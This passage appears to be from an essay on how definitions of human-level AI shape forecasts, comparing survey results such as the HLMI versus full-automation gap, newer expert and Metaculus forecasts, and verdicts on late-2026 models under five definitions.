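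Van Rooij and colleagues say that replacing workers with AI requires a growing number of hidden, badly paid workers. Those who label data before the model is finished are more like teachers, but those who secretly take over whenever it gets stuck are part of the system. A test that ignores them will overestimate what the machine can do.

Goals are harder to classify because people often supply them while the system is running. A manager who asks a machine to look after a ward doesn't become part of the machine, just as a patient who asks a nurse for help doesn't become part of the nurse. But if the manager has to keep telling the machine what to do next because it can't work out what looking after a ward involves, the manager is doing some of the machine's thinking.

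Human data may also become less important. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rules determine whether care is good, so machines will probably need people's judgements about it for much longer, though perhaps only during training.

### How the routes compare

Suppose a program can suggest 1,000 drug doses in a second and a nurse needs ten seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes nearly three hours. A faster interface would barely help, because she spends most of that time reading and thinking. If she checks only the doses that look unusual, the work finishes sooner, but the hospital is relying on the program alone for the rest.

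A program is also easier to copy than a human-machine pair. A hospital could run the same program on a thousand wards if it had enough computers, but a thousand human-machine pairs would need a thousand trained nurses as well.

| | Integrated route | Computational route |
|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Usually the person, while the system runs | People, through training and requests; perhaps the system itself later |
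| Speed limit | How fast the person can read, think and respond | Computing power, and how fast events in the world happen |
| Scope for copying | Software copies easily, but every new pair needs another person | The whole system can be copied if there are enough computers |
| Dependence on people | People do part of the work | People supply data, ratings and goals, or a brain to scan |
| What a test would measure | The skill of a particular pair, which may be mostly the person's | The skill of the machine alone, if nobody is secretly helping |

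## How the definition changes the forecast

Nobody can judge whether a forecast of human-level AI was right until someone says what would count. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next 12 months in his annual *State of AI Report*, and the last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich gives no definition, so nobody will know how to score it. The omission matters because Benaich does score his predictions. Of the previous year's ten, he marked two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

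### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Even when the terms are defined, a small change of wording can move the forecast date by decades. The best-known example comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question, with 1,714 answers, was about HLMI, which requires unaided machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labour", which requires the same for every *occupation*.

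Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reached 50 per cent, alongside the results of two earlier surveys.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
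| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is odd, because jobs consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too, so the two dates should be close together.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* called it a "framing effect", which implies that both questions are about the same event, but the published version is more cautious. Respondents may not connect jobs and tasks as closely as the definitions do. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate dates for the automation of four jobs, including surgeon, and then think of a job that would be among the last automated.

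That last difference seems the most likely to matter. Respondents who have just imagined the last human priest or nurse will probably predict a later date for the end of all human labour. Researchers could check this by asking half the respondents about full automation first.

Forecasts also varied with the form of the answer. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

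People who cite the survey sometimes change the definitions by accident. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, describes HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, where the survey says "and". With "or", a machine that did every task worse than humans but more cheaply would qualify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

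### Unaided machines and human customers

"Unaided" rules out any system that needs a person to correct its work, but the definition doesn't specify whether instructions count as help. Counting them would be strange, since human workers get instructions too. If they don't count, most of OpenAI's October proofs were unaided, because the model worked from a single prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not, because Levent Alpöge steered the search.

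Both questions also exclude advantages that come from being human. People may still want a human pianist or priest, however well a machine does the same things. "Full automation of labour" could therefore arrive while many people still had jobs, and neither 2047 nor 2116 is a forecast of when human work will end. Respondents may have overlooked this exclusion. A question about occupations probably makes people think of customers more than a question about tasks does, which could be another reason for the gap between the two dates.

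Therapy is a hard case because people rate the same words as more empathic when they believe a person wrote them. Suppose that clients also recovered faster solely because they believed their therapist was human. Respondents should apparently ignore this advantage, since it doesn't come from anything the therapists do, but a clinic that cared about its clients would be wrong to ignore it.

### Newer forecasts

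Katja Grace ran another round of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. Several other groups have made forecasts since the 2023 round.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), and published their latest answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasting website Metaculus asks *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It also has a stricter question about "general" AI, and Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of that question. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a series of milestones in the automation of AI research.

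| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | A commercial AI beats 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | September 2025 | One system passes a short list of set tests | April 2027 |
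| Metaculus, "general" | March 2026 | One system passes a harder list, which includes robotics | September 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. This implies an overall chance of only about 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional chance rises from 50 per cent in 2050 to 75 per cent in 2065, so the overall median is probably in the late 2050s.

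That is surprisingly late, because the panel's AGI should be easier to build than HLMI in most ways. It doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a person. The experts also answered two and a half years later, after a lot of progress, yet gave a later date than 2047. The definitions can't explain this, so the two groups must have had different expectations or reacted differently to the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a third group, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. They had chosen to take part in a survey about AI progress, and many were probably more excited or worried about AI than the average researcher.

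By contrast, the Metaculus questions have clear criteria, but these may not match what people mean by general intelligence. Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick thought models had already met every criterion for "weakly general" AI except one involving an old Atari game. The date that question resolves may therefore depend on when someone makes the effort to get a model through the game under the required conditions. The stricter question may not be strict enough either. Traders in a tiny market on another forecasting site, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is too weak at 76 per cent. That market's outcome will depend on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the stricter criteria AGI.

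Older forecasts deserve less weight because most of them have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast was at least clear enough to check, and one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about a year later.

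### Five verdicts on the models of late 2026

Aguilera Briones tested a typical claim that AGI had arrived against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on performance, failed under definitions based on a list of abilities or on learning efficiency, and had no clear result under the economic definition. The table below applies five definitions to the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

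| Definition | Verdict | Deciding evidence | Does creative or socio-emotional competence decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute Turing test | Almost certainly met | GPT-4.5, a much weaker model, passed in 2025 | Yes, social skill does |
| ARC Prize: learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not shown | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, but its games involve few human skills | Yes, both do, because the games barely test them |
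| *A Definition of AGI*: full marks in ten domains | Probably not met | GPT-5 got no marks for storing long-term memories, and nobody seems to have published later scores | No, memory does |
| OpenAI's charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Undecided | Nobody has measured how much of all paid work the models do better | Perhaps, depending on how much paid work needs it |
| HLMI: every task, unaided, better and more cheaply | Not met | The models can't wire a house or put in a drip | No, physical work does |

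The row for ARC Prize would have been a plain "no" a year earlier, when Aguilera Briones could cite a best competition score of 24 per cent on puzzles that people find easy. That score is now out of date, and the remaining doubt is about skills that the games don't test.

Machines don't yet meet the definition of HLMI because they fail at physical work, so the dispute about whether they can be creative or comforting doesn't currently affect the result. It would matter if robots became good electricians and nurses' assistants. The definition covers every task, so machines would fall short if they failed at even one, and the last such task could easily be supporting a patient through a year of illness.

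### If the system has to include a person

Nobody seems to have published a forecast for general intelligence under a definition that requires people and machines to be joined. Ray Kurzweil comes closest. He predicts that brains will be connected to the cloud in the 2030s, but he doesn't think machines need the connection to reach human level.

Such a forecast would need different evidence from the usual ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group as Lifland and colleagues, includes a simple example of the usual kind. Let $u$ be how many times faster programmers at an AI company work with AI than without it. If the extra speed, $u - 1$, doubles every $d$ months, the number of months until it reaches a target is:

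$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{target}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that $u$ was 2 and that the extra speed, $u - 1$, was doubling every five months. He set the target at $u = 20$, the point at which the company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 would take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The group's full model connects trends like this to computing power and better algorithms. Its November forecast is earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

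The measure initially covers people and machines working together, but the forecast ends when the people are no longer needed. Someone who believes that general intelligence needs people would say the trend can't continue to that point, or that reaching it wouldn't prove much. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 milestone compares AI systems doing research without people to the best people working without AI. It doesn't address whether a team of both would do better than either.

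A forecast for the integrated route would have to predict at least four other things:

1. A person and a machine together meet a stated standard that neither meets alone, on a wide range of tasks that includes creative work and care.
2. They keep this advantage when a better model replaces the old one.
3. An interface can carry whatever the person contributes.
4. Enough people learn to use it well.

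The difficulty of the third milestone depends on the interface it requires. If a keyboard is enough, the milestone was met decades ago. If the system needs an implant, forecasters would have to predict when healthy people will accept brain surgery to do something they can't already do by talking or typing. They would need data on infections, how long electrodes last and how quickly adults learn to use the implant. Faster computers would not shorten the time needed to follow patients in trials.

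Trends in computing power would say little about any of this. Suppose the person's part takes a fraction $h$ of the time a joint task needs, and faster computers speed up the rest by a factor of $k$. The whole task then speeds up by:

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If the person's part takes a tenth of the time, making the machine 10 times faster makes the whole task about 5.3 times faster. Making the machine 1,000 times faster raises that to 9.9, and no amount of computing power can raise it above 10. Improving the person's part would take better training or a better division of labour, which chip sales don't measure.

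More computing power could even make the integrated route impossible. If a new model does as well alone as with a human partner, as happened in chess, the second milestone is not met. The right forecast might then be that a general intelligence that needs people will never arrive, even though the machines would be better than ever.

### Moving the goalposts

Critics often complain that people raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people dismiss an ability as mechanical once a machine has it, so that they can remain special. Chess mattered less as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue won, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. Someone from 1995 who used today's chatbots would probably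 say that AI had reached human level.

The usual reply is that the old tests measured the wrong thing. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says a machine that does well on an exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do. For example, a person who passes a bar exam can usually notice that a client is hiding something. People chose such tests because one ability in humans is a sign of others, but machines have turned out to be able to have one without the others.

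Deep Blue showed that a machine can play great chess without being good at anything else, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. But critics could dismiss every test this way once a machine passes it. A fair critic should explain what the old test missed and describe the new one before seeing how machines do on it. ARC Prize meets this standard fairly well, because it has replaced its puzzles several times but kept the aim of comparing how efficiently people and machines learn.

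Definitions of human-level AI have also become less demanding. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, lubricate a car, and "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and came to cover only what a person can do at a computer. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers non-physical tasks, follows this narrower idea.

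Minsky's definition already included office politics and jokes, and the 1955 Dartmouth list included creativity, so neither social skill nor creativity is a new requirement invented to exclude machines. But it would be moving the goalposts to require skill at comforting people and then, once a machine had it, to require that the machine also feel sorry for them.

A lot of money can depend on how AGI is defined. Under an agreement from October 2025, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reaches AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify any announcement that it has. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition should come with a record of who wrote it, who profits from it and who can change it. That seems sensible even if the definition is a good one, because people with a financial interest in a definition shouldn't be the only ones to judge it.

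### Dropping the term

Some people would rather stop talking about human-level or general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural" and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She thinks different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

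"Human-level" suggests a single scale with an important threshold. A machine that was bad at music and jokes could be well below that threshold and still help design a dangerous virus, and a machine could cross it without anything dramatic happening. The term may also lead people to expect consciousness. Laws that refer to AGI could apply to very different systems depending on the definition, and the computer scientist Pei Wang thinks no regulation could fit all the definitions.

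It seems right to drop the term "human-level AI" from forecasts. Lifland and colleagues mostly do without it, and their milestones are easier to argue about because each describes a choice that a company could face. People will still want to compare machines with themselves for other purposes. A patient might reasonably ask whether a machine is as good as a nurse, but whoever answers has to specify which nurse and which parts of the job.

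Replacing the term with milestones is also risky because forecasters tend to choose what they can measure or what matters most to AI companies. None of the newer forecasts in the table has a separate milestone for care. For example, nobody seems to have published a date by which patients will be no more frightened and no sicker after six months with a machine nurse than with an experienced human nurse.
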